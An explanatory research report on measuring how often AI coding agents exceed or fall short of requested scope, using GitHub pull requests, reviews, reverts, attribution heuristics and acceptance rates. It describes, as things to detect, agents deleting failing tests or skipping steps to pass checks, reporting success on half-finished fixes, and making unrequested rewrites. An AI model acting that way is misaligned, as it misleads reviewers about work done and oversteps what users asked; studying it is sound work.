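# Measuring scope failures of AI coding agents from pull requests, review edits and reverts

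## The life of an agent's code change and the traces it leaves

An AI coding agent is a program, built around a large language model, that takes a request in plain language and carries it out by reading, editing and running code. Developers give agents jobs that range from one-line corrections to whole features, and much of the resulting code enters software projects through the same process as code from human contributors. GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, stores each proposed change along with its date, the account that submitted it, the discussion around it and the outcome. Anyone studying how agents behave on real work can use these records to see whether people accepted the code as submitted, cut it down, finished it themselves or later removed it.

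These records might show whether agents do more or less than their users asked for. Unrequested changes take time to review and add code that nobody decided to have. Missing work can be harder to spot, since nobody has a reason to look for it when the change seems finished.

### From commit to merge

Most projects track their code with a program called Git, which stores the files and their full history in a *repository*. The history consists of *commits*, which are timestamped bundles of changes, each with a descriptive message and a named author (Willison, 2026). Git can compare any two states of the code and produce a *diff*, a list of the lines removed and added. An edited line appears in the diff twice, once as a deletion and once as an addition.

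A contributor normally works on a *branch*, a line of commits separate from the main version, and then opens a *pull request*, which proposes that the project take the branch in. Automated checks, known as continuous integration (CI), immediately build the program, run its tests and often enforce a house style. In a *review*, somebody else then reads the diff, comments on the whole or on single lines, and either approves the change or asks for more work, which the contributor adds in further commits. Finally, a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, *merges* the branch into the main version or *closes* the pull request without merging it, though some pull requests stay open. A merged change can still be undone with a *revert*, a new commit that reverses an earlier one, and both commits stay in the history.

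Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, identify five roles of a pull request: it groups changes for testing and merging, lets reviewers inspect them, preserves the reasons for a decision, shows who proposed a change and who approved it, and gives outsiders a way to contribute. Combining these roles is convenient for analysts because a single page holds the proposal and most of the reaction to it.

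### What the agent does with a request

The request may be a sentence typed into an editor or chat window, or an *issue*, an entry in the project's list of bugs and feature requests, that someone assigns to the agent. The agent searches the repository for the relevant files, reads them, edits some, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again. When it stops, it commits the result to a branch, writes a title and description, and opens the pull request. The developer can watch this and reject individual edits in an interactive tool, but may see nothing until the pull request arrives if the agent runs on a remote server.

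Agents often stay involved after that. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a paper that presents a dataset of agent pull requests, describes a case in which GitHub's agent Copilot received an issue and submitted a patch, then replied to a human reviewer's comment and pushed another commit. According to GitHub's documentation for Copilot, a reviewer who wants a change can mention the agent in a comment, ask it for a separate pull request, or fetch the branch and edit it by hand. When mentioned in a comment, the agent normally adds commits to the same branch.

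However, not every later commit is a correction. Willison says that most changes to his own projects now come as pull requests that Claude Code or Codex opened for him, and that he keeps iterating inside the pull request until the feature is complete. He is both the requester and the reviewer, and a new commit may implement a new request.

### The volume of agent work

Agents wrote the first draft of 110 million GitHub pull requests in September 2026, according to GitHub's yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026). That was more than 40 percent of the month's total, up from 17 percent in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) puts the September count at roughly six times the March count.

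An older figure of 17 million agent pull requests a month still circulates with the wrong date. Treude and Baltes give it for June 2026, citing a press article from that month, but it is the figure for March. The podcast AI & I attributes it to "March alone" when introducing an interview with GitHub's chief operating officer. LongPort's *AI Agents Arrive, GitHub Is "Swamped"*, which relays reporting by The Information, says agent pull requests rose from about 4 million in September 2025 to over 17 million in March 2026. A sixth of 110 million is a little over 18 million, so the counts are consistent.

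GitHub counts only pull requests whose first draft came from an agent it could detect, so its number is a minimum, as Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. An outside count is much lower. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) found traces of an agent in 21 percent of the public pull requests it sampled up to the end of October. The gap does not show that either count is wrong, because GitHub's activity totals generally include private repositories and the two counts may detect agents differently.

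Numbers of this size are the main reason to use field records. A scope failure that affected one agent pull request in a thousand would have occurred 110,000 times in September. GitHub's guide for reviewers, *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, observes that one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch, while human capacity for review has not grown.

The same growth quickly makes the research out of date. The AIDev dataset holds 932,791 agent pull requests and stops at 1 August 2025. At the September 2026 rate, GitHub receives that many in about six hours. In a post on its outages, GitHub (2026) says that agent-driven development accelerated sharply from the second half of December 2025, so AIDev describes agents, and how people used them, before that acceleration.

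### Scope, overreach and underreach

Suppose a user reports that a small booking program, set to European dates, reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March instead of 3 April. The maintainer passes the report to an agent and asks it to fix the date-parsing bug (*parsing* means turning text into a value the program can use). The bug is in two functions: `parse_date`, which reads a date alone, and `parse_datetime`, which reads a date with a time of day. A competent programmer would change a few lines in each and add a test.

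In one version of the example, the logging rewrite, the agent repairs both functions and then rewrites the logging module, which records what the program does. Nobody asked for the rewrite, and the repair works without it. In another version, the half fix, the agent repairs `parse_date`, leaves `parse_datetime` unchanged and reports success.

The *scope* of a request is the requested work plus whatever else is needed to deliver it. *Overreach* means changes outside that scope, like the new logging module. *Underreach* means requested or plainly required work that the agent left undone, like the second function.

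Most of the difficulty is in deciding which changes were needed. The maintainer never mentioned tests, but if the project expects a test with every bug fix, the tests are in scope. If the repaired functions had produced a new kind of error that the logging module could not print, a two-line edit to that module would also have been in scope. A list of changed files is therefore very little evidence of whether an agent stayed in scope. Rojas reports that about 87 percent of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79 percent of those without a detected agent. This difference in breadth may come from the kinds of job people give agents. Even the ideal date fix changes two files, one for the functions and one for the tests.

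The definitions also leave out quality. Rewriting the logging module would be overreach even if the new module were better and the maintainer were glad to have it. Both failures can occur in the same pull request, as when an agent repairs one function, skips the other and rewrites the logging module. A study that scores each change on a single scale from "too little" to "too much" cannot record both.

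### What each stage can leave behind

If the developer works in an interactive editor, the first trace may appear before any pull request exists. The developer sees the edits to the logging module and rejects them. The vendor's telemetry, the usage data that the tool sends back to the vendor, can record the rejection, but the public pull request will show no sign of the edits. With the half fix, there is no unwanted edit to reject. At most, the developer types a second message about `parse_datetime`, which stays in the conversation.

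Automated checks may well pass both versions. The half fix passes if no test gives `parse_datetime` a European date. GitHub's guide recommends that reviewers require a new test that fails on the old code, but this would expose the half fix only if someone asked for such a test for each function. The guide also warns that some agents get past a failing check by removing tests or skipping steps. In the date example, deleting a failing test would be both overreach and underreach, because the agent would be making an unrequested change that hides unfinished work.

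Review produces the clearest evidence, because people write down what bothers them. One reviewer may ask why the logging module is in the diff, and another may point out that `parse_datetime` has the same problem. Instead of commenting, a reviewer may make a *reviewer edit*, a change between the opening of the pull request and its merge, made by a person or by the agent at a person's request. Removing the logging changes suggests that the agent did too much, while adding the missing repair suggests that it did too little. Some projects squash a branch into a single commit when they merge it, so the main history holds only the outcome and the analyst has to go back to the pull request for the steps.

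Closing a pull request is a much vaguer signal. The maintainer may close the logging rewrite because of the logging, because a colleague fixed the bug first, or because the project takes no code from agents. GitHub's guide describes another ending, in which the reviewer leaves careful comments and the agent never gives a useful answer. An acceptance rate, the share of pull requests that projects merge, doesn't distinguish between these cases. Merging is no clearer, since the reviewer may have wanted the new logging module or may have scrolled past it. The guide opens by telling readers they have probably approved an agent's pull request "without realizing it".

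Traces left after the merge take longer to appear. Suppose the new logging module changes the log format and breaks a script that reads the log. The maintainer, in a hurry, reverts the whole commit, which also removes the correct date repair. The half fix leaves a different trace. Before the merge both functions were wrong in the same way, but now they disagree, so a booking with a time lands in a different month from a booking without one. Eventually someone notices and writes a *follow-up fix*, a later change that corrects a fault introduced by a merged one. Analysts can also measure code survival, meaning how long added lines stay unmodified, but a programmer may replace the agent's logging code either because it was never wanted or because the program's needs changed.

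| Trace | In the date-parsing example | What it hints at |
|---|---|---|
| Review comment that objects to extra changes | "Why is the logging module in here?" | Overreach |
| Reviewer edit that deletes the agent's lines | The logging changes disappear before the merge | Overreach, weakly: the lines may just have been bad |
| Review comment that asks for missing work | "`parse_datetime` has the same bug" | Underreach |
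| Reviewer edit that adds lines | The reviewer repairs the second function | Underreach, weakly: the reviewer may have had a new idea |
| Follow-up fix | A later commit makes the two functions agree | Underreach if it finishes the requested work, otherwise neither |
| Edit rejected in the editor | The developer refuses a change | Neither by itself |
| Merge or closure | The maintainer decides, often without a reason | Neither by itself |
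| Revert | The whole commit goes, good repair included | Neither by itself |
| Later rewriting | Someone replaces the agent's lines months afterwards | Neither by itself |

### The label that no record has

None of these records has an "out of scope" field, even in a dataset as detailed as AIDev. AIDev covers 33,596 pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks GitHub users add to show interest), with 39,122 discussion comments, 19,450 comments on particular lines, 28,875 review verdicts, 88,576 commits and 325,500 dated events. A GPT model also labeled each of these pull requests with a purpose, such as bug fix or feature, but the logging rewrite and the half fix could both be labeled bug fixes.

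Often the request is missing too. AIDev has only 4,923 links between those pull requests and issues, so at most 15 percent of the pull requests have a linked issue to compare them against. For many of the others, the best remaining evidence of what the user wanted is the pull request's description, which the agent has usually written itself after finishing the work. If the description lists "improved logging", a reader who never saw the request may assume the logging was part of it. Li and colleagues leave open how well such descriptions match the code.

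So an analyst has to infer scope from reactions, and reactions depend on the reviewer as much as on the agent. Some invented numbers show how far this can mislead. Say that 100 pull requests in 1,000 overreach and that reviewers notice and trim 40 of them. Say that reviewers also delete lines from 90 of the remaining 900, for bugs or clumsy naming. The share with deletions is then

0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.13.

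Only 40 of the 130 trimmed pull requests overreached, and another 60 overreached without being trimmed. The measured rate of 13% is close to the true rate of 10% because these two errors partly offset each other. If reviewers became busier and trimmed half as often, the measured rate would halve even if the agents' behavior stayed the same.

The available records are also changing. Treude and Baltes point out that a review held inside a conversation with an agent leaves no comments on the pull request, so a study may count the change as unreviewed, and that a project which turns off pull requests disappears from samples of new ones. Zed, a company that makes a code editor, turned them off for the repository of its tool Delta, where 33 people had committed 570 changes by 16 September 2026. By contrast, Entire, a company whose product works alongside Git, saves the prompts and the agent's actions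 with each agent-written commit, and Propel, a vendor of review tools, has proposed attaching a structured statement of the agent's goal and scope to the diff. Either would give an analyst something closer to the original request, but the analyst would still have to judge whether the date fix needed a new logging module.

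## Finding agent-written changes and choosing a human baseline

An analyst measuring how often agents exceed their scope needs to know which changes an agent wrote. The analyst also needs human-written changes for comparison, because people overreach too. For example, a programmer fixing a date bug may also tidy the logging. *Attribution* means deciding from public traces whether an agent wrote a change and, if so, which agent, and it produces both groups. An agent change that goes undetected usually ends up in the human group.

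### The marks agents leave

Agents have no standard way of signing their work. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, collected the marks of about three dozen tools and counted matches on GitHub on 20 October 2025. For six agents, the most productive search pattern of each kind returned these counts (a dash means that they list no pattern with more than 250 matches):

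| Agent | Branch name | Author or co-author of a commit | Pull request label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2.1 million | 305 | 2.3 million |
| Claude Code | 20,700 | 2.7 million | – |
| Copilot | 338,000 | 190,000 | – |
| Cursor | 209,000 | 206,000 | – |
| Devin | 49,800 | 14,800 | – |
| Jules | 1,500 | 10,100 | – |

A *bot account* belongs to the agent itself. Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules each have one, and changes matched exactly to these accounts are almost always agent-written. This method misses Codex, which has no bot account, and most of Claude Code's output. It also misses agent code that a developer commits by hand.

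Searching by branch name is the best way to find changes written by Codex, whose branches begin with `codex/` unless the user changes the prefix in the settings. Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code use similar prefixes. The search misses agent code on branches that a person named.

*Labels* are tags on a pull request. Of these six agents, only Codex leaves many of them, and they are easy to remove. A second study by Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, *Agentic Much?* (2026), mentions an automated job designed to remove the Codex label.

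Researchers can identify Claude Code's work mainly from the text of commit messages. By default, it adds a phrase such as "Generated with Claude Code" and a *co-author line*, which begins `Co-authored-by:` and credits a second contributor. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, point out that Claude Code users can replace this text, and that Cursor's users and administrators can turn off its co-author line. Microsoft changed the default for Copilot's co-author line in three consecutive releases of its VS Code editor, so a jump in the number of Copilot commits may only reflect a new default. Some developers instruct the agent never to credit itself instead of changing the settings. Squashing a branch into one commit can also remove these lines from the main history.

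Files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which hold standing instructions for an agent, are weaker evidence. They show that someone set up an agent in the project, but not who wrote any particular change.

When all the marks are missing, even the people involved may disagree about whether AI wrote a change. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said that AI had only autocompleted code. The commits carried no signature, so a dataset built on signatures would count the pull request as human-written.

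### A census with several detectors

Searching for a single mark can miss most of an agent's commits. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched the December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026 versions of World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million Git repositories. They combined four methods, searching for exact bot addresses, phrases in commit messages, suffixes that some tools add to the developer's name, and configuration files. In the October 2025 version, the combined search found 850,157 Claude Code commits. The bot address alone found 28,154 of them, or 3.3 percent.

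To validate the search, the researchers checked 495 matches by hand. The *precision*, the share of matches that were correct, was 100 percent for bot addresses and 92 percent for configuration files. Between the October and April versions, it rose from 75 to 90.5 percent for message phrases and from 79 to 87 percent for name suffixes. Some of the false matches were people named Claude. The *recall*, the share of all agent commits that the search finds, is unknown because checking matches cannot reveal the commits that the search missed.

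The census also has at least one gap. It records no Cursor commits by October 2025, although the GitHub search that month returned 206,000. Khosravani and Mockus had tried a name suffix that Cursor turned out not to use, so their zero probably reflects a missing search pattern.

Even so, they found agent commits in 315,426 projects between December 2025 and April 2026. In those projects, the agents' share of commits rose from 1.6 percent in December to 6.7 percent in March, excluding ordinary bots.

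### What AIDev contains

Most studies of agent pull requests use AIDev, the dataset of Li and colleagues. Its pull requests come from 116,211 repositories and date from 24 December 2024 to 1 August 2025. Khosravani and Mockus set its composition beside their own commit counts:

| Agent | AIDev pull requests | Share of AIDev | Commits in the census, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 87.3% | 843 |
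| Copilot | 50,447 | 5.4% | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 3.5% | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 3.2% | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 0.6% | 850,157 |

An average over the full dataset therefore describes Codex almost exclusively. Claude Code is scarce because, according to Robbes and colleagues, its workflow did not include pull requests until 29 September 2025, two months after the collection ended. During the months AIDev covers, the census found Claude Code commits in 7,102 repositories, 79 percent of which are missing from AIDev. The commit search, in turn, found only 37 of AIDev's 84,704 Codex repositories.

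Pull requests and direct commits also contain different kinds of work. Khosravani and Mockus used the same classifier to sort Devin's pull requests and its direct commits. New features made up 45 percent of the pull requests but 21 percent of the commits, while fixes made up 27 percent of the pull requests and 46 percent of the commits. They did not match the two samples by repository, but the gap is large, so conclusions from pull requests may not apply to code that agents commit directly.

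AIDev includes comments, reviews and diffs only for pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars. This subset holds under 4 percent of the dataset's pull requests and comes from 2,807 repositories, about 2 percent of the total. Dozens of papers at the 2026 Mining Software Repositories (MSR) conference, whose research challenge used AIDev, depend on this subset. One of them, *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick* (Oukay, Begoug and colleagues, 2026), covers 33,580 of these pull requests and their 86,315 commits.

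Human pull requests are much scarcer. The paper by Li and colleagues lists no table of them, but a later release added one. *AgenTag* (2026), a study of attribution, had 6,618 human pull requests and 33,580 from agents after cleaning. About 5 percent of the human ones contained an explicit agent identifier, so some of the contamination was visible.

Studies also need to state which version they used. Horikawa and colleagues used version 5, which was collected through 31 March 2026 and so includes the rapid growth of that winter.

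### How many projects use agents

In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes and colleagues studied projects instead of individual changes. They searched 128,018 GitHub projects, each with at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, for files, authors, branches and labels associated with 63 agents. Two of the researchers checked about 400 matches of each main type. They found one clear error among 398 pull requests and eight among roughly 400 commits. The doubtful file matches were borderline cases.

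By 21 February 2026, 15,467 projects had agent files or listed them in `.gitignore`. Another 12,951 had agent activity only in their commits or pull requests. Together, these projects make up 22.2 percent of the sample.

The study's upper estimate tries to add the projects that leave no trace at all. Among projects with agent files, only 61.03 percent also had visible agent commits. If projects without such files reveal themselves at the same rate, the 12,951 stand for

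12,951 ÷ 0.6103 ≈ 21,220 projects,

and the total becomes (15,467 + 21,220) ÷ 128,018, or 28.7 percent. The assumption is hard to test. Some projects with agent files may have tried an agent once and given up, in which case the correction is too large. Robbes and colleagues think undercounting is the more likely error, partly because many projects went on editing their agent instructions after the visible agent commits had stopped.

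Both estimates leave out the newest projects because the researchers drew their list in August 2025. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) describes agents as "already ubiquitous" in newly created projects and reports that agents built many of these projects almost entirely.

### Detecting agents without marks

Separating agent code from human code by style is much harder than telling agents apart. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, distinguished five agents with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 97.2 percent, but every pull request in that test came from one of the five.

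Horikawa and colleagues tested detectors on 2.7 million commits after masking the agents' signatures. Agents had written 5.9 percent of the commits, judging by the original signatures. The best detector on this set found half of the agent commits, but about two-thirds of the commits it flagged were labelled human (precision 0.332). It relied mostly on message length. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. When the researchers compared commits of similar size from the same repository and month, one detector's chance of ranking a Claude Code commit above a human one fell from 79 to 54 percent, where guessing gives 50.

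Using such a detector to clean up a human baseline would introduce its own bias. It would exclude people who write long messages and make large changes, so the baseline would look more restrained than people are.

### Three human baselines

The closest comparison is between changes a developer submitted with an agent and changes she wrote herself in the same project. This controls for her skill, her standing with the maintainers and the project's rules, but not for the task, since she chooses which jobs to delegate. It also relies on developers known to use agents, whose unmarked changes are the most likely to contain hidden agent work.

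The analyst could avoid that by using only what she wrote before her first agent commit, but then the human and agent commits would come from different periods. In the repositories that Horikawa and colleagues studied, the median human-labeled commit changed 16 lines in both 2020–21 and 2023–24, and 21 between June 2025 and August 2026. People may be working differently, or some of the recent "human" commits may be unsigned agent work. With an old baseline, the analyst would count the whole shift as a difference between agents and people.

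A baseline from the *same repository and period* keeps the project's rules, reviewers and state of the code the same, though not the author or the task. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares security-related agent pull requests with human ones from the same repositories, and Khosravani and Mockus use the same projects and periods for their revert rates. This baseline is probably the best default, because it doesn't require authors who have worked both with and without an agent. It can still mislead when a project has stopped accepting outside pull requests and only insiders remain.

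Some analysts also match changes by size, which is a mistake when studying scope. The logging rewrite is large because the agent overreached, so pairing it with an equally large human change hides the difference under study.

An *unmatched sample* holds nothing fixed between the agent and human changes. Robbes and colleagues compared 790 Claude Code commits with 88,704 human commits that another team had sampled from 116 repositories. New features made up 36 percent of the agent commits and 17 percent of the human ones, while routine chores made up 7 percent and 31 percent, respectively. They suggest that this is because agent projects are younger and because older kinds of bot already handle many chores. Such a comparison can show how the two sets of commits differ, but not how much of the difference is due to the agent.

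### What lost marks do to a comparison

Suppose that agents wrote 1,000 changes and people wrote another 1,000, and that 20 percent of the agent changes and 8 percent of the human ones overreach. The true gap is 12 percentage points. Now half of the agent changes lose their marks and land in the human baseline, which grows to 1,500 changes. Its overreach rate becomes

(1,000 × 0.08 + 500 × 0.20) ÷ 1,500 = 12 percent.

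The 500 marked changes still overreach at 20 percent, so the analyst measures a gap of 8 points, and a third of the difference has vanished. In general, if *a* is the agents' share of all changes and *m* the share of agent changes that lose their marks, the contaminated part of the baseline is

*c* = *am* ÷ (*am* + 1 − *a*),

and the measured gap is (1 − *c*) times the true one. Where agents write a tenth of the changes, losing half the marks costs only 5 percent of the gap. Where they write four fifths, it costs two thirds, and the 12 points shrink to 4. The same rate of lost marks therefore does more damage every year that agents spread.

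Since *m* is unknown, it makes sense to report a range for the true gap. A measured gap of 8 points implies a true gap of 8.4 points if contamination is 5 percent, the share visible in AIDev's human pull requests, and 12 points if it is one third.

In data from Robbes and colleagues, the median agent-assisted commit adds 31 lines and the median human commit adds 11. They expect the real difference to be larger because the human group includes unmarked agent commits. That follows only if marked and unmarked agent changes are alike, and developers who check an agent's work closely may also be the ones who commit it under their own names. If 26 percent of the 500 marked changes in the example overreached and 14 percent of the 500 unmarked ones did, the agents' true rate would still be 20 percent, but the baseline would be 10 percent and the measured gap 16 points, larger than the true gap of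 12.

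## Computing acceptance rates and comparing vendors' figures with independent ones

The simplest measure to compute from agent changes and a human baseline is an acceptance rate. The numerator is always the number of merged pull requests, but researchers and vendors choose different denominators, and that choice can change a rate by more than the difference between two agents' rates.

### Open pull requests and waiting time

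Let *M* be the number of merged pull requests, *C* the number closed without merging and *O* the number still open. Two rates are common:

rate among opened = *M* ÷ (*M* + *C* + *O*)

rate among decided = *M* ÷ (*M* + *C*)

Suppose an agent opens 100 pull requests and that, by the day of data collection, maintainers have merged 60, closed 20 without merging and left 20 open. The acceptance rate is 60 percent of all the pull requests opened, or 75 percent of the 80 that have been decided. Once the maintainers decide the remaining 20, the final rate will be between 60 percent, if they merge none of them, and 80 percent, if they merge them all.

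The acceptance rate among decided pull requests is a good forecast only if the open ones are eventually merged as often as the decided ones were. They will probably be merged less often, because most merges happen quickly. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, collected about 112,000 pull requests from June to August 2025. Half of the merges of human pull requests in their sample came within 24 minutes of opening, so a pull request that has waited a month is unusual. They count open pull requests in the denominator because, they argue, an agent may have taken up developers' effort without resolving anything. The drawback is that a pull request opened an hour before data collection counts as a failure.

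The team behind .NET, Microsoft's software development platform, has published enough detail to compute both rates. Between 19 May 2025 and 22 March 2026, GitHub's Copilot agent opened 878 pull requests in the team's main repository, `dotnet/runtime`. Maintainers merged 535, closed 253 and left 90 open. The team reports a "success rate" of 67.9 percent, which is the rate among decided pull requests. The rate among all opened pull requests is 60.9 percent. The choice matters much more for March alone, because 54 of that month's 140 pull requests were still open. The team reports 72.1 percent for March, which it calls preliminary, but the 62 merged pull requests are 44.3 percent of those opened.

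A fixed waiting period avoids most of this trouble. The analyst picks a number of days, *k*, and computes

*A*(*k*) = pull requests merged within *k* days of opening ÷ pull requests opened at least *k* days before collection.

Counting only merges within *k* days of submission gives every pull request the same time to succeed. With *k* = 30, a merge on day 31 counts as no merge, and the sample excludes the last month of submissions. It makes sense to report rates for two or three values of *k*, because an agent used in slow, carefully reviewed projects will look worse at 7 days than at 90. Otherwise, a study can at least publish the merged, closed and open shares separately, as *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) does, so that readers can calculate the acceptance rate with or without open pull requests.

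### Which submissions belong in the sample

The acceptance rate in AIDev depends on the filter. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) took AIDev's closed pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars. Projects had merged 6,774 of 11,048, or 61.3 percent. They then removed 1,249 pull requests that no human had commented on, of which 595 had been merged and 654 rejected. That left 6,179 merged out of 9,799, or 63.1 percent. The rate barely moved because the filter removed similar numbers of merged and rejected pull requests.

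The popularity threshold has a larger effect. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) uses the AIDev repositories with more than 100 stars and finds that 24,014 of 33,596 pull requests, or 71.5 percent, were merged. That total includes open pull requests. Leaving them out can only raise a rate, yet the smaller sample of decided pull requests has a lower rate, 63.1 percent. Part of the reason is that OpenAI's Codex, which has a high acceptance rate, supplied 65 percent of the larger sample and 41 percent of the smaller one. If each agent kept its rate from the smaller sample but had its share from the larger one, the overall rate would be 66.6 percent. The mix of agents therefore accounts for about 3.5 of the 8.4 points between the samples.

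*Drafts*, pull requests that the submitter has marked as unfinished, are harder to handle. Popescu and colleagues point out that Copilot can open a draft on its own, while Codex opens a pull request only after a person approves. If each agent attempts 100 tasks and its users like 60 of the results, Copilot may open 100 pull requests and get 60 merged. Codex's users may discard the other 40 results in the chat window, so Codex opens only 60 pull requests and all are merged. The agents did equally well, but their acceptance rates are 60 and 100 percent. Excluding drafts doesn't solve this, since it would remove Copilot's failures from the count while Codex's would still be missing. An analyst can still report drafts separately and compare each agent with its own earlier record.

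Some pull requests were never candidates for merging. In `dotnet/runtime`, 59 of Copilot's pull requests changed no lines, typically because the developer had abandoned the task or the issue was already fixed. Maintainers had closed 56 of them by the time of the count. Excluding those 56 raises Copilot's acceptance rate among decided pull requests from 67.9 to 73.1 percent. This matters for measuring scope because an agent that finds nothing to fix and changes nothing has acted correctly, yet the usual formula counts the closed pull request as a rejection. Other pull requests are opened only to trigger a project's automated checks. An analyst should exclude both kinds from the human baseline as well as from the agent's figures.

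The last choice is whether to count pull requests merged by the account that submitted them. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the submitting account merged 77.5 percent of the accepted agent pull requests in AIDev's 100-star subset, compared with 57.6 percent of the accepted human ones. If only merges by another account counted as acceptance, the agents' acceptance rate would fall from 71.5 percent to 16 percent, or about 5,400 of 33,596 pull requests.

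That stricter rate would treat agents unequally. Codex's pull requests appear under the developer's name, so a developer who merges one also counts as its submitter. Copilot and Devin submit from bot accounts, so when a developer requests a change from either of them and merges it, the record shows two parties, even though one person requested and accepted the work in both cases. A fairer rate would treat the person who gave the agent the task as the submitter, where the record names that person. It would not show whether anyone reviewed the change.

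### A comparison with the same authors' own work

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) is an early study, but it is still the best-designed comparison of how often agents' and people's pull requests are accepted. The researchers searched GitHub for pull requests whose descriptions contained "Generated with Claude Code". They took those submitted between 24 February 2025, when Anthropic released the tool, and 30 April 2025, in repositories with at least 10 stars. They found 797 and dropped 54 that were still open, leaving 743.

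For each repository and author, the researchers then drew an equal number of pull requests without the Claude Code phrase. Many authors had not submitted enough of these in the same two months, so the researchers extended the search for human pull requests back to 30 April 2024. They still found no matches for 176 of the agent pull requests, which they excluded. The final sample had 567 pull requests in each group, from 157 projects.

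| | Merged | Closed without merging | Acceptance rate | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 475 | 92 | 83.8% | 1.23 hours |
| Human | 516 | 51 | 91.0% | 1.04 hours |

The difference in acceptance is statistically significant, while the difference in time to merge is not. The acceptance gap is 7.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 3 to 11, assuming all pull requests are independent. The actual uncertainty is somewhat larger, because pull requests from the same author and project tend to have the same outcome.

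As with any same-author baseline, the agent and human pull requests cover different tasks, and some of the human ones may be unmarked agent work. In this comparison, Claude Code's pull requests included far more work on tests and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). The 176 exclusions also limit the result to developers who still wrote a fair amount without the agent.

Excluding open pull requests probably raises the 83.8 percent acceptance rate a little. If that rate held for all 743 decided pull requests, about 78 percent of the 797 opened would have been merged. Five of the 92 rejected pull requests existed only to run automated checks, and leaving them out would raise the original rate to 84.5 percent. Neither adjustment helps much in assessing the gap between agent and human pull requests, because the study gives no matching counts for the human group.

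Popescu and colleagues, using a broader sample from the following summer, found the opposite order, with projects merging a higher share of Claude Code's pull requests than of human ones. Their human group came from GitHub at large and was not matched by author or project, so it included newcomers and strangers to a project. Watanabe and colleagues compared the same developers' pull requests with and without the agent, and the ones without it had an exceptionally high acceptance rate. The different baselines are a likely reason for the reversal, though the studies also treat open pull requests differently.

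### How the ranking of agents changes

Claude Code can rank above or below people depending on the baseline, so rankings of agents against each other deserve similar caution. The table gives acceptance rates for five agents. The first two columns come from AIDev (to August 2025). The next two come from *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), which extended AIDev to collect data from Python projects with at least 100 stars, up to 20 November 2025. The last comes from the June 2026 edition of Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, a tracker of public GitHub activity.

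| Agent | *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*: 100+ stars, all opened | Peralta and colleagues: 500+ stars, decided, with a human comment | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues: decided, raw | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues: decided, modelled | Amplifying: public GitHub, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 61.0% | 79.1% | 84.3% | 91.5% |
| Codex | 82.6% | 71.0% | 90.7% | 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 58.7% | 70.3% | 59.6% | 80.5% |
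| Cursor | 65.2% | 71.4% | 54.5% | 63.9% | 66.4% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 53.6% | 37.7% | 43.0% | 61.3% |

Codex, Cursor and Claude Code each lead at least one column. The first two columns both use AIDev, but Copilot is last in the first and ahead of Devin in the second. One likely reason is that many of Copilot's draft pull requests were still open, which would lower its acceptance rate among opened pull requests but not among decided ones.

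The two Python columns use the same 9,227 pull requests but have different agents in first place. The raw rates give every pull request equal weight, so a project with hundreds of them has a large influence. For the modelled rates, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues fitted a *mixed model*, a regression that allows each repository its own tendency to merge, and predicted each agent's rate in an average repository. Codex's rate fell from 90.7 percent raw to 73.5 percent modelled, which suggests that much of its output went to projects that merge nearly everything. Claude Code moved into first place, but its rate is based on only 191 pull requests from 22 repositories, and its lead over Codex is not statistically significant. The evidence for Devin's low position is stronger, since its modelled rate is significantly below those of Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Pull requests by people had a raw rate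 of about 85 percent in these projects.

Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Catching Up To Anthropic in AI Coding* reports figures from a separate dataset of more than 300,000 pull requests, from the startup Modu. Developers approved 74.3 percent of the pull requests from Codex and 73.7 percent of those from Claude Code. Both rates are well below those in Amplifying's 2026 edition, where the two agents' rates are also close.

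In `dotnet/runtime`, Copilot's merge rate among decided pull requests rose from 41.7 percent in May 2025, its first month, to about 71 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft's team attributes the rise to learning which tasks to assign and how to write instructions. The underlying models also improved over those ten months, and the merge rate doesn't show how much each change contributed. A ranking from mid-2025 is therefore poor evidence about the same products at the end of 2026.

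### What vendors have published

A vendor's figure is easiest to check when it comes with a numerator, a denominator, a population and a date, but few of the available figures have all four.

Cognition, the company that makes Devin, reports in *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* that customers and other users now merge 67 percent of the agent's pull requests, up from 34 percent a year earlier. Cognition doesn't give counts or explain how it treats open pull requests. The review draws on examples and metrics from customers, including large banks. In AIDev, projects had merged 53.8 percent of Devin's pull requests by August 2025, and the figure is lower still in the Python sample.

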